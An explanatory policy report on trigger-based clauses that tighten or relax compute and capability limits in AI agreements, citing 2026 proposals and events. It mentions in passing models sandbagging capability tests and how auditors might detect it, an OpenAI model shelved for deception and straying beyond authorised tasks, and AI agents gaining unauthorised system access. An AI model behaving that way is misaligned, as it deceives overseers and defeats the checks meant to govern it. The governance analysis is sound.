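# Verifiable trigger-based adjustment clauses in AI compute and capability agreements

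## What an adjustment clause is and why fixed AI limits go out of date

An adjustment clause is a provision that changes a limit in an agreement when a stated event occurs, without a new negotiation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews treaties drafted by researchers to limit how states and companies train the most powerful AI models, and proposes a new treaty that contains such a clause. If AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test AI models for danger, find that a model under development poses an unacceptable risk, the states in the treaty must make sure that its development pauses.

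An adjustment clause has six parts. The first is the quantity it limits, which in this proposal is the training of models above a set amount of computation. The second is the trigger, the event that sets the clause in motion, which here is the institutes' finding. The third is the evidence. The institutes would test the model at intervals during development, with more access to its inner workings than an ordinary user has, and could require the developer to submit a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that risks stay below a stated level. The fourth is the body that decides whether the evidence suffices, which is again the institutes. The fifth is the size of the change, which here is a complete stop to work on the model. The sixth is a way to reverse the change, but the proposed treaty's terms don't specify when a paused project may restart or what must be shown first.

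That omission is common. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, observes that early work on such agreements has dealt mostly with the restrictions and very little with how to loosen them. Finke defines a relaxation condition as one that raises a limit once it is met, and counts ending the agreement as the extreme case. Finke surveyed older agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mostly regulate how a dissatisfied state may leave. The opposite of a relaxation condition is a tightening trigger, which lowers a limit, delays work or, as in the pause rule, stops it.

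### What the limit counts

Most proposals limit training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. An upper limit on one model's training compute is called a compute cap. Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's governance team has drafted an agreement to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability.

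A compute cap can also limit the computing capacity a party may run. Capacity is a rate, in FLOP per second, and its usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to perform 10²⁴ operations, which works out at just under 10¹⁵ operations per second for each chip, with no idle time. At that rate, 16,000 H100s would need about 18 hours. A cap on capacity therefore determines how long a party would need to train a particular model, and so how long other parties would have to notice, but it does not by itself rule out any model.

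A capability threshold is a level of ability, shown in tests, at which an obligation begins. Scholefield and colleagues describe one test that could support such a threshold, a randomised controlled trial of whether non-experts could create a biological weapon, which the researcher Righetti suggested. Cheaper tests, such as asking a model hard questions about biology, give results that are easier to dispute. A model that cannot answer the questions is probably safe in that respect, but one that can may still be of little use to a non-expert trying to make a weapon.

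### Why a fixed limit loses its meaning

Drafters favour compute caps largely because, as MIRI points out, a developer can estimate the FLOP of a training run before it starts, and outsiders who monitor the chips can check the total. Training compute also tracks a model's ability, but only roughly, and the relationship changes over time.

The same number of operations yields a more capable model each year because researchers keep finding better training methods and better data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year, and MIRI reports that more recent data suggest a faster trend. If negotiators set a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP because models of that size are harmless when they sign, a developer could train a much stronger model under the same cap three years later. Finke therefore assumes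 that a compute cap will not pause AI development, even if it is below the amounts that developers commonly use.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes several developments besides better training methods that weaken a fixed limit on training compute. A developer can spend more computation when the model is in use (called inference), for instance by having it reason at length or by generating many answers and keeping the best. Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one, can give comparable ability for much less training. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the current threshold regimes and finds that all of them attach duties to training compute and none to inference. The most concrete of them, the European Union's AI Act, presumes that a model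 poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which triggers extra duties but does not cap training. Lowering this threshold every year would correct for better training methods but would do much less about inference, because a developer can add that computation after the training run has passed inspection.

An agreement could instead try to stop the research that makes fixed limits go out of date. MIRI's draft agreement restricts research into better training methods, and *The Closing Window* (2026) considers a similar regime, with a training threshold, monitored chips and curbs on research that would undermine them. If the curbs worked, a fixed cap would take much longer to go out of date. Whether they would work is disputed, since a research idea leaves far less trace than a data centre. MIRI's draft does not rely on them entirely and also allows the thresholds to be changed.

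The cap may also have been wrong from the start. Nobody knows how much training compute a dangerous model needs, as MIRI admits. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals whose hard caps differ by a factor of a thousand, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. A cap that is too high doesn't protect anyone, while one that is too low blocks useful AI for no benefit, and the agreement would need a way to raise it.

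MIRI would rather limit ability directly, but a developer learns what a model can do only after training it, when it may already be impossible to contain. Forecasts do not solve this problem. The best-known method uses scaling laws, formulas fitted to past training runs that relate training compute to cross-entropy loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. Someone still has to convert that loss into an ability that matters to a treaty, such as helping to design a pathogen. The formulas also hold training methods and data quality constant, but in practice both change, which is why the compute cap goes out of date.

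Testing after the fact also has problems. Scholefield and colleagues note that rewording a prompt can change a model's score considerably, and that nobody can list in advance every dangerous ability or every way AI might cause harm. They cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A treaty that named particular tests and pass marks would therefore tie its members to the testing methods in use when they signed.

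An adjustment clause states a limit in compute and allows it to change in response to later findings about ability or efficiency. The limit is stated in compute because compute can be measured early, whereas ability, the real concern, becomes apparent only later. The limit needs adjusting because the ability that a given amount of compute produces changes over time.

### Automatic and conditional clauses

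Lawmakers and drafters already accept that thresholds need revision, but they mostly leave it to someone's discretion. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains that under the AI Act the European Commission can update the FLOP threshold by delegated act, which does not need full approval by the Parliament. Scholefield and colleagues report that a draft treaty by Miotti and Wasil would have its members meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold, and that Heim and Koessler want revisions as often as every couple of months. These arrangements provide powers and occasions to revise the threshold, but they lack a trigger, an event that obliges someone to consider revising it.

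In an automatic clause, the trigger changes the limit with no further consent, as with a cap that falls by a fixed fraction every January. In a conditional clause, the trigger only allows someone to decide whether to change it. The Frontier Act, a bill that members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, has a conditional provision. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary could also decide not to act.

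Real proposals often combine automatic steps with judgement. Under the pause rule of Scholefield and colleagues, the institutes use judgement to make their finding, but the pause then follows without a vote by the states. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an outline for US legislation on 30 November 2026 that also combines them. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), it includes a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help to develop its successors. The wait would start automatically, but a qualified agency could decide to extend it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The same article reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to its own new models, with an exemption for safety work. This is a company rule and does not bind any other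 party.

A party that expects a rival to stall will want the limit to move automatically when the trigger occurs. A party more worried about false alarms will want a decision between the trigger and the adjustment. An automatic clause shifts the disagreement from whether to move the limit to whether the trigger occurred.

### Agreements in force in December 2026

No adjustment clause has come to light in any AI agreement now in force, but one could exist in company contracts or chip-sale deals, which often stay private. Even some government arrangements are hard to inspect. The US administration set up a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models under an executive order of 2 June 2026. On 9 September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) was still asking the president to publish the framework.

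The most prominent public agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being President Trump's preferred name for AI. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of controls:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, with attention to cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and ensures that they do not break into other systems.
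- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the faults it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company fixes the faults.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump described it as morally binding. It establishes no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so the companies' audits will be hard to compare. None of its reported terms caps training compute, sets a capability threshold, or names an event that would change what a company may do. If an auditor found a company's safeguards broken, the board committee would have to make sure they were repaired, but the reported terms do not require training to stop in the meantime.

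The nearest thing to an adjustment clause between states comes from the summit that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, held in Washington in late September 2026, where the two governments agreed to a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for notifying each other. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computer systems in either country.

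In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue had begun and the two sides were establishing the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. After Trump and Xi met again that month in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such commitment in the written statements.

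An incident channel has something like a trigger, but the trigger leads to a message, and there is no limit to adjust. A limit does not look close either. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes Trump as saying, on the day both governments confirmed the channel, that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes".

### Outside verifiability and stability

Any future adjustment clause should be tested for outside verifiability and stability. A clause is verifiable from outside if someone independent of the party under the limit can confirm that the trigger occurred and that the party then obeys the new limit. It is stable if all parties, including the one that loses by the change, stay in the agreement and comply after the limit moves.

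The pause rule has difficulty with both. Scholefield and colleagues recognise that a safety institute may be able to run the most thorough tests only on models from its own country, because these tests need deep access and security clearances. China would then have to accept an American institute's verdict on an American model, and vice versa. Placing outside evaluators inside the companies, as Amodei's outline also proposes, would help a domestic regulator more than a foreign rival. A simpler trigger would be easier to confirm, but Finke warns that such triggers generally track the risk less accurately. For example, everyone can agree that a date has passed, but the date doesn't show whether the danger has grown or shrunk.

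A finding against one country's model could make the agreement less stable, because it stops that model while its rival's work continues. Finke assumes that the signatories cannot shut down one another's AI projects. If so, a great power keeps to the agreement mainly because breaking it would damage its reputation. A state whose leading project has just stopped would have to weigh that damage against falling behind its rival.

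## Choosing the triggers that tighten a limit

Four kinds of event can trigger a tighter limit: a developer reaches a set amount of training compute, a model shows a dangerous ability in tests, AI takes over a measured share of AI research, or a model causes harm or nearly does. Several proposals combine two or more of these triggers because the ones that are easiest to confirm tend to track danger least closely.

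### A compute level

A compute trigger depends on the number of operations in a training run. The developer knows this number first, but others can supply part of it. Scholefield and colleagues propose that cloud companies report how much computing capacity each customer uses, and that the trade in AI hardware be reported too. A developer that owns its data centres has no cloud company to report on it, so the hardware records matter more.

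A trigger based on planned compute gives warning before training begins, while one based on compute already used gives more warning the further its threshold is below the final total. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a column hostile to Amodei, puts today's most advanced models at about 10²⁷ FLOP. At MIRI's assumed speed per chip, 100,000 H100s would take almost four months to reach that total and would pass 10²⁵ FLOP on the second day.

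Most proposed thresholds are much lower than that. Scholefield and colleagues list thresholds for international oversight that run from 10²¹ FLOP, in a draft by Miotti and Wasil, to 10²⁵, from the campaign group PauseAI. A draft treaty by Tolga Bilge would allow only a joint international laboratory to develop models above 10²³ FLOP, and would allow nobody to develop them above 2.5 × 10²⁵. If Hot Air's figure is right, the leading developers have passed all of these thresholds by a factor of 40 or more. Such thresholds can still be used to determine who must accept oversight, but not to give warning of anything new.

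Developers can avoid a compute trigger in the same ways that make any fixed cap go out of date, such as distillation and using more computation when the model runs. If the total counts only pre-training, the long initial run on general data, they can also move work to later stages. Researchers disagree about whether the total should include later training and the computation spent running the model. Provoking the trigger is harder, because a rival can't push someone else's training run over the threshold. But if one party's crossing tightened the limit for everybody, a party that was behind could make a large and pointless run just to hold back the leader.

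### A capability shown in tests

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that uses compute only to select which models need examining. The safety institutes would set and revise the compute threshold, decide how to calculate it, and may add other measures to it. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and risk management. The treaty would ideally cover both civilian and military models. It has no exemption for an international research institute, whereas several rival proposals would reserve the largest models for one. Scholefield and colleagues think the treaty could be effective only if both the United States and China joined.

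The pause rule is ambiguous about who bears the burden of proof. Under one term, the institutes must be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden on the developer. Under another, states are to pause development if the institutes determine that the model does pose such a risk, which puts the burden on the institutes. If the tests are inconclusive, development would stop under the first term but continue under the second.

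The researchers reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues disagree on the same point. Righetti, who suggested the bioweapons trial, wants tests that would clearly persuade policymakers and the public that a model is dangerous enough to justify a pause. Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide positive evidence of safety, as other high-risk industries do. They concede that developers can't currently show how a system reaches its conclusions, and in practice they would accept broader risk assessments. A pause that requires proof of danger will tend to come late. Requiring proof of safety for every model would, taken literally, stop almost everything above the threshold today.

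Capability tests generally provide a later warning than compute does, though the periodic testing the treaty requires during development shortens the delay. The developer can also strongly influence the result. Some developers claim they can get better performance from their own models than outside testers can, because they know how to prompt those models. If so, a developer could avoid the trigger by withholding that knowledge.

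It could also train the model to do badly in tests, which is known as sandbagging. To catch this, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals for US regulation, suggests that auditors could train the model further on the tested tasks to see whether its scores jump. It also suggests that automated AI auditors could search the company's research for training that taught the model to underperform. How far anyone can rely on such tests is a large, separate problem.

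### Amodei's capability thresholds

Amodei's outline for US legislation relies even more on capability. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles, the fifth of which is pacing the frontier. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei prefers blocking models to capping computing power. An agency could block the training or deployment of a model that passed certain capability thresholds without equivalent gains in safety. Amodei suggests that CAISSI, an AI safety body within the US standards institute NIST, could set the thresholds, but proposes no values. According to Hot Air, the agency could act even if a model posed no imminent risk. That is a lower bar than the "imminent catastrophic risk" in the Frontier Act.

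Press accounts differ on what would count as safety keeping up with capability. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes a set standard that a model would have to meet at each level of capability. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes a block that applies when capability passes a limit without a corresponding improvement in protection.

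An agency applying the rule could check a set standard item by item, for example whether a company keeps its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on restricted machines. But to judge whether an improvement in safety corresponds to a gain in ability, it would need a scale for comparing the two, and none of these accounts mentions one.

An agency that blocks training also has to act before there is a finished model to test. It could test partly trained versions or rely on a forecast, which would have all the weaknesses of scaling laws.

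OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's outline, proposes a series of capability thresholds, which might help here. Developers would show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI thinks the criteria for the first threshold should focus on whether people can still monitor the model, because more capable models have become harder to monitor. It favours measuring capability by perplexity, alongside other evaluations.

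Perplexity is a way of expressing cross-entropy loss, the prediction error that scaling laws forecast. If the average loss per token (a word or part of a word) is *L*, measured in natural logarithms, then

perplexity = e^*L*

A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain about the next token, on average, as if it had to choose among eight equally likely ones. Lower scores are better. Developers can calculate perplexity throughout training, so tracking it could give earlier warning than testing a finished model's knowledge of pathogens. OpenAI has published how its perplexity scores have changed over time, and Diario TI reports that Amodei welcomed the measure as a step towards a common yardstick.

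Perplexity would still be a rough trigger. Scores are comparable only if companies use the same text and divide it into tokens the same way (or correct for the difference). Later training could also make a model much better at, say, writing software without lowering its perplexity on ordinary text. And someone would still have to decide what level of perplexity is dangerous, which is also a problem with scaling laws.

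Other critics doubt that capability rules would bind companies at all. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz worries that a determined company could game any risk report the law required. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and keeps a separate policy of its own. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently ban AI too powerful for humans to control, Common Dreams reports. That ban would still need a threshold for deciding which models are too powerful.

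### The case for limiting compute instead

Larsen and Dean (2026) argue in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that almost any scheme for slowing AI needs reliable accounts of compute, even one based on safety requirements. A rule that slows development must either reduce an input, such as compute or labour, or impose a safeguard that makes the inputs less productive. Either way, a company could obey the rule on some of its chips and ignore it on the rest, so someone has to account for all of them.

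Larsen and Dean propose that each company log every job on its chips, classify the jobs by whether they help make models more capable, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to verify. In their example, a company spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research. A cap of 20% would shift most of that to serving customers, with smaller amounts for safeguards and other research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration in which AI improves AI, by a year. They think this would most likely not be enough to prevent AI from taking over, and would use the year to set up something more durable.

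A compute limit also leaves less room for favouritism. AI Futures Project notes that the limit would apply equally to all frontier companies, whereas a government could use judgements of risk to punish a company it disliked. Amodei's agency would face the same suspicion, since it would judge both a model's capabilities and its safeguards.

The case has two weak points, which its supporters admit. Larsen and Dean say that capabilities research is hard to define precisely and that much research improves both safety and capabilities. The AI Futures Project concedes that a constant limit on the share of compute gains most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak, although time is worth more later, when the risks are greater and AI can help with safety work.

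AI Futures Project therefore suggests adjusting the compute limits based on measured capability. In its example, companies would have to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and 25% on published safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. The government would adjust these minimums as capability changed, measuring it with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and ideally some private tests as well.

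This seems a better answer to Amodei than a fixed cap, but it brings back the incentive to sandbag, because a company that scored lower would face a looser limit.

Anthropic still includes compute as a criterion. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a framework Anthropic published in June 2026, under which a government agency could block or withdraw models that pose unacceptable risks. It would apply only to developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic would review these criteria at least once a year and eventually replace the compute threshold with a capability threshold, because it expects dangerous models to need less compute over time.

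Hot Air criticizes the same 10²⁵ threshold in draft legislation that Anthropic circulated in Congress. It calls the threshold outdated because it is 1% of the compute that frontier models now use, and notes that California and New York set theirs at 10²⁶. In the June framework, at least, the financial tests would exempt most of the small developers that a 10²⁵ threshold would otherwise cover.

### OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

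Companies also set conditions for themselves, and in September 2026 one of these stopped a release. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

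OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and decided how to act on the results. Its decision stopped a release, whereas the Conditional AI Safety Treaty would act at an earlier stage. Outsiders could check that GPT-6.1 Astra did not appear in October and that OpenAI released a different model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. But they can't tell from the public reports what score OpenAI required, how far short the model fell, or whether staff kept using it internally, perhaps to help build its successor.

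OpenAI has since written that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to do safety and security work, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It did not name GPT-6.1 Astra, so it is still unclear how the pause relates to the shelved release.

Anthropic's recent delay is no easier to check. The company moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, and according to Mynavi News it will wait longer if the improvements are inadequate by then. A critic quoted by Hot Air called this a missed schedule presented as moral restraint. Without inside access, no one can tell which explanation is right. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access, might be able to, but thezvi reports that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised,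 partly to protect intellectual property.

The GPT-6.1 Astra case suggests that a bad test result can hold back a commercial product. It is much weaker evidence that a similar rule would work between rivals, because OpenAI could have changed its own standard at any time and outsiders might not have known.

### AI that does AI research

A third approach bases the trigger on how much of the work AI already does in building the next model, rather than on what a model could do to the public. The worry is that automated research could speed up progress so much that safety work and governments fall behind.

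The Institute for Progress, a think tank, has proposed a trigger of this kind. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues respond to an open letter in which AI company employees asked governments to pace AI development. If pacing becomes necessary, they would start by specifying the thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a threshold is exceeded, the government would give AI companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

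This is a milder response than a pause. Fist and colleagues aren't sure that slowing down would do more good than harm, and they worry that a government would do it badly. They therefore recommend preparations that would have few downsides, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research proves harmless. They also want to avoid disadvantaging the more cautious companies and countries.

Someone would still have to choose what to measure. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) reports on a workshop at which 20 participants from universities, industry, civil society and government broadly agreed on two thresholds, with measurable indicators for each. AI Futures Project models the effect of its compute minimums from a single milestone, AI's full automation of software engineering. A trigger could also be based on how much AI speeds up progress, which is closer to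 the underlying worry. A company could have AI write nearly all its code and still advance only a little faster if the computation needed for experiments were the bottleneck.

Measuring how much a company's own AI speeds up its progress requires data that only the company has. Diario TI, citing TechCrunch, reports that the independent evaluator METR found that Anthropic's rate of capability progress had almost doubled over the past year, mostly because the company used its own AI. Anthropic withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons. A domestic regulator might be able to demand that evidence, but a foreign government would find it much harder to get.

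Fist and colleagues want companies to publish more about their progress towards automation, but recommend against legally requiring it. They would require public disclosure only of how companies manage the risks. An agency applying their thresholds would therefore need another way to get the figures, such as confidential reports or evaluators inside the companies.

The figures would also have to be recent. Fist and colleagues put the doubling time of AI's abilities in software development at seven months. Anthropic's June framework provides for a risk report at least every six months. By the time a report is six months old, an ability growing at that rate will have increased about 1.8-fold. The trigger should give warning before automation produces its most dangerous results, but perhaps not long before.

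The easiest definition to evade would be one that required humans to be absent. According to Diario TI, Amodei distinguishes using AI to help with development from full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor without human participation. If full self-improvement were the trigger, a company could keep one employee to approve each step and say that the trigger had not been met. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a US bill from June 2026, has a similar weakness. It would require reports on internal models that have shown they can materially accelerate or automate AI research "when unprompted". Read literally, this would not cover a model that did the same work on request.

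Having companies grade their own models doesn't remove the problem. Diario TI reports that OpenAI has rated GPT-6.2 Astra at its high level for self-improvement, but a rival would have to trust that rating.

A rule based on the age of models would not require measuring automation. AI Futures Project suggests that companies could do AI research using only models trained at least nine months earlier, and Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days works on the same principle. Auditors would only have to decide whether a given use of a model counted as AI research, which AI Futures Project thinks is feasible with some trial and error.

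### An incident

An incident trigger responds to something that has already happened, such as a model breaking into a computer system or someone stealing a model's weights. It usually gives later warning than the other three triggers, although a minor incident may come before a serious one. Its main advantage is political, since Scholefield and colleagues expect that the public and policymakers may act only on evidence of concrete harm. They want companies to be required to report incidents, and citizens to be able to report them too.

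The speed of the trigger depends on the reporting deadline. Fist and colleagues note that the Frontier Act would require a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours and to state whether it involved internal use. Anthropic's June framework would allow 15 days. Under that deadline, a company could know about a serious failure for two weeks before the limit changed.

People outside the company can often see an incident if they are its victims, but they are unlikely to see one that happens on the company's own machines. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Amodei as writing that neither a security incident nor any credible concern about one caused the delay to Anthropic's next model. That may well be true, but an outsider would find it very difficult to confirm that nothing had happened.

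Of the four, this trigger creates the most awkward incentives. If reporting an incident slows the company that reports it, the company has a reason not to look hard for incidents, or to record them as ordinary software faults. A rival also has a reason to cause one, such as by tricking the company's model into attacking somebody. If an incident at one company tightened the limit for all of them, a rival would gain less by provoking it, but careful companies would be slowed by another company's carelessness. Protection for whistleblowers, which Fist and colleagues want Congress to legislate, would make concealment riskier. Companies would also have less reason to hide an incident if the penalty for hiding it were clearly worse than the slowdown for reporting it.

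### Stopping only if others stop

With any of these triggers, a company or country may fear being the only one to stop. In June 2026, Anthropic called for a verifiable slowdown or pause if several frontier labs in several countries stopped under the same conditions. This would require verifying the other labs' conduct as well as the danger that led them to consider stopping.

Such a condition protects a party from stopping alone, but it can't start a pause, because no lab will stop if each waits for the others. The labs would need to agree on a date, or on one of the four triggers, that applied to all of them at once. They would also need some way to see one another's work. OpenAI complains that it has to make important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards, and cites this as a reason for publishing its perplexity scores.

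It is unclear how far Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, would support a pause. In November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. A pause that verifiably included Chinese labs would largely address that concern. He also cited the benefits of AI and a belief that companies can build it safely, which would count against a pause whoever joined it. thezvi would like Amodei to state plainly whether a pause would be desirable if all the relevant parties took part.

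The table compares the four triggers as they would look to a party outside the company concerned.

| Trigger | How early it warns | What outsiders can observe | How easily a party can manipulate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute level reached | Before training, if it applies to planned runs | Cloud use and hardware sales, but not hidden capacity | Moderately: move work to later training or to use |
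| Capability shown in tests | During development at best, once the ability exists | Little without deep access to the model | Easily, unless auditors can detect sandbagging |
| Automation of AI research | Before the fastest progress, perhaps only by months | Very little, since the company holds the data | Easily: keep a human nominally in charge |
| Incident | Usually after some harm or a near miss | Harm to outsiders, but little that happens in-house | Easily: fail to report one, or provoke one at a rival |

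## Choosing the conditions that relax a limit

Developers will try to meet a relaxation condition whether or not the danger has passed, just as they will try to avoid a tightening trigger. Finke expects companies with a stake in frontier AI to put substantial effort into satisfying whatever condition an agreement contains, regardless of its purpose. Other groups may work just as hard to keep the limit in place after AI has become safe to develop. A good condition has to track the risk despite pressure from both sides.

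Drafters need to settle the condition for relaxing a limit, or at least who will write it later, before anyone signs. A state that accepts a cap on training compute gives up some of the benefits of AI and will want to know for how long. It will also want a plausible way out, because its view of AI is likely to change faster than its views in other areas of policy. Finke reports that some people see the lack of consensus about how a limit would end as a barrier to having one.

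Finke considers a case in which the NATO countries and China cap the compute of training runs, then raise the cap in steps as they meet successive conditions.

### Finke's four criteria

Finke judges relaxation conditions by accuracy, verifiability, preservation of sovereignty and precedent.

An accurate condition shows whether the signatories have dealt adequately with the risks of advanced AI. To write one, they must agree on why they are limiting AI, which is harder than agreeing on the limit. If one government fears engineered pandemics and another fears mass unemployment, a condition about pandemics would not reassure the second.

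A condition is verifiable if it is unambiguous whether it has been met and all the signatories trust the evidence. Inspections that check whether a party obeys the cap may not help much in verifying such a condition. Counting chips, for example, does not measure progress in safety research.

Preserving sovereignty means leaving each state room to act on its own judgement, including by withdrawing. Finke thinks a state with too little room is more likely to break the agreement. Precedent matters because states may trust a condition more if it has worked in an earlier treaty.

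Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This order assumes that the governments involved fear AI roughly as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and that they expect unrestricted AI to raise economic growth substantially. Strong fear makes them more willing to accept unfamiliar or intrusive arrangements, as states did when they let international inspectors into their nuclear facilities. The expected growth makes accuracy more important, because keeping a limit for too long would hold that growth back. Finke also assumes that the United States leads China by about seven months. A larger lead would allow conditions that are more accurate but harder to verify and with less precedent.

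Ranking verifiability third is hard to reconcile with Finke's assumption that states comply mainly to protect their reputations. A state that exceeds the cap early will lose its reputation only if others can show that the condition had not been met, and if the condition is vague, the state can argue that it had. Verifiability should therefore probably rank higher in agreements between rivals.

### Seven kinds of condition

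The table gives Finke's grades for seven options, from the most to the least accurate, with the criteria in Finke's order of importance.

| Relaxation condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Absence of AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
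| Joint global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Fixed term | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal for extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Deference to a later specification | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

No option scores high on both accuracy and verifiability. The grades are qualitative judgements by one researcher, Finke, who rates the precedent for having no condition as low in the text but medium in the table.

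An agreement with no relaxation condition could still end. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties can end a treaty at any time if they all consent. A party may also be able to leave after a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances. Finke thinks the most likely example is a country outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the countries inside it.

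Unanimous consent to relax a limit would be a fairly good sign that the risk had fallen, but one party could withhold its consent long after the risk fell. A country that was behind when the limit began might have a reason to do so. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post about a proposed agreement between the United States and China, says that China is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie.

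A withdrawal clause avoids that problem by letting a state leave when it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. This preserves sovereignty, but each state judges for itself whether the condition is met, and its departure is not evidence that AI has become safer. Finke would include such a clause, with four months' notice, only because a country outside the agreement might develop frontier AI.

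With a fixed term, the agreement expires on a set date unless the signatories vote to extend it. Everyone can confirm the date. But developers who expected no extension could spend the final year buying chips and preparing large training runs, which would make the danger rise sharply on expiry. To prevent this, the signatories might have to restrict the preparations too, which would be harder to enforce. Lobbyists could also organise around the date.

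The high verifiability grade for an absence of incidents looks too generous. Courts already have ways to assess damages, but it may be unclear whether to attribute the harm to an AI system or to its user, owner or manufacturer. The AI Risk Repository, a database of such events, recorded 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. A condition that required no incidents would probably never be met, so drafters would have to specify which incidents were serious enough to count.

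This condition is as easy to manipulate as an incident trigger, since causing an incident would keep the limit in place and hiding one would help to end it. The objection Finke considers most important is that even an honest record would prove little about the future, because it would cover only models that the agreement allows. A few years without incidents involving those models would be weak evidence that much stronger ones were safe.

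A joint global project would replace the race between companies with a single effort, which could spend more on safety without the risk of losing. The limit would end for the project and continue for everyone else. Signatories could easily see whether such a project exists, but they would still have to decide when it could build stronger models. The project might also become more powerful than any of its members, so most states would be reluctant to create it. If the condition required a particular country to join, that country could keep the limit in force by staying out.

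### What a safety condition would have to measure

Progress in preparedness should be the best option by Finke's ranking, since it is the only one graded high for accuracy. Preparedness includes AI safety research and society's ability to cope with the effects of AI, such as stronger cyberattacks and lost jobs. But there is no agreed way to measure it.

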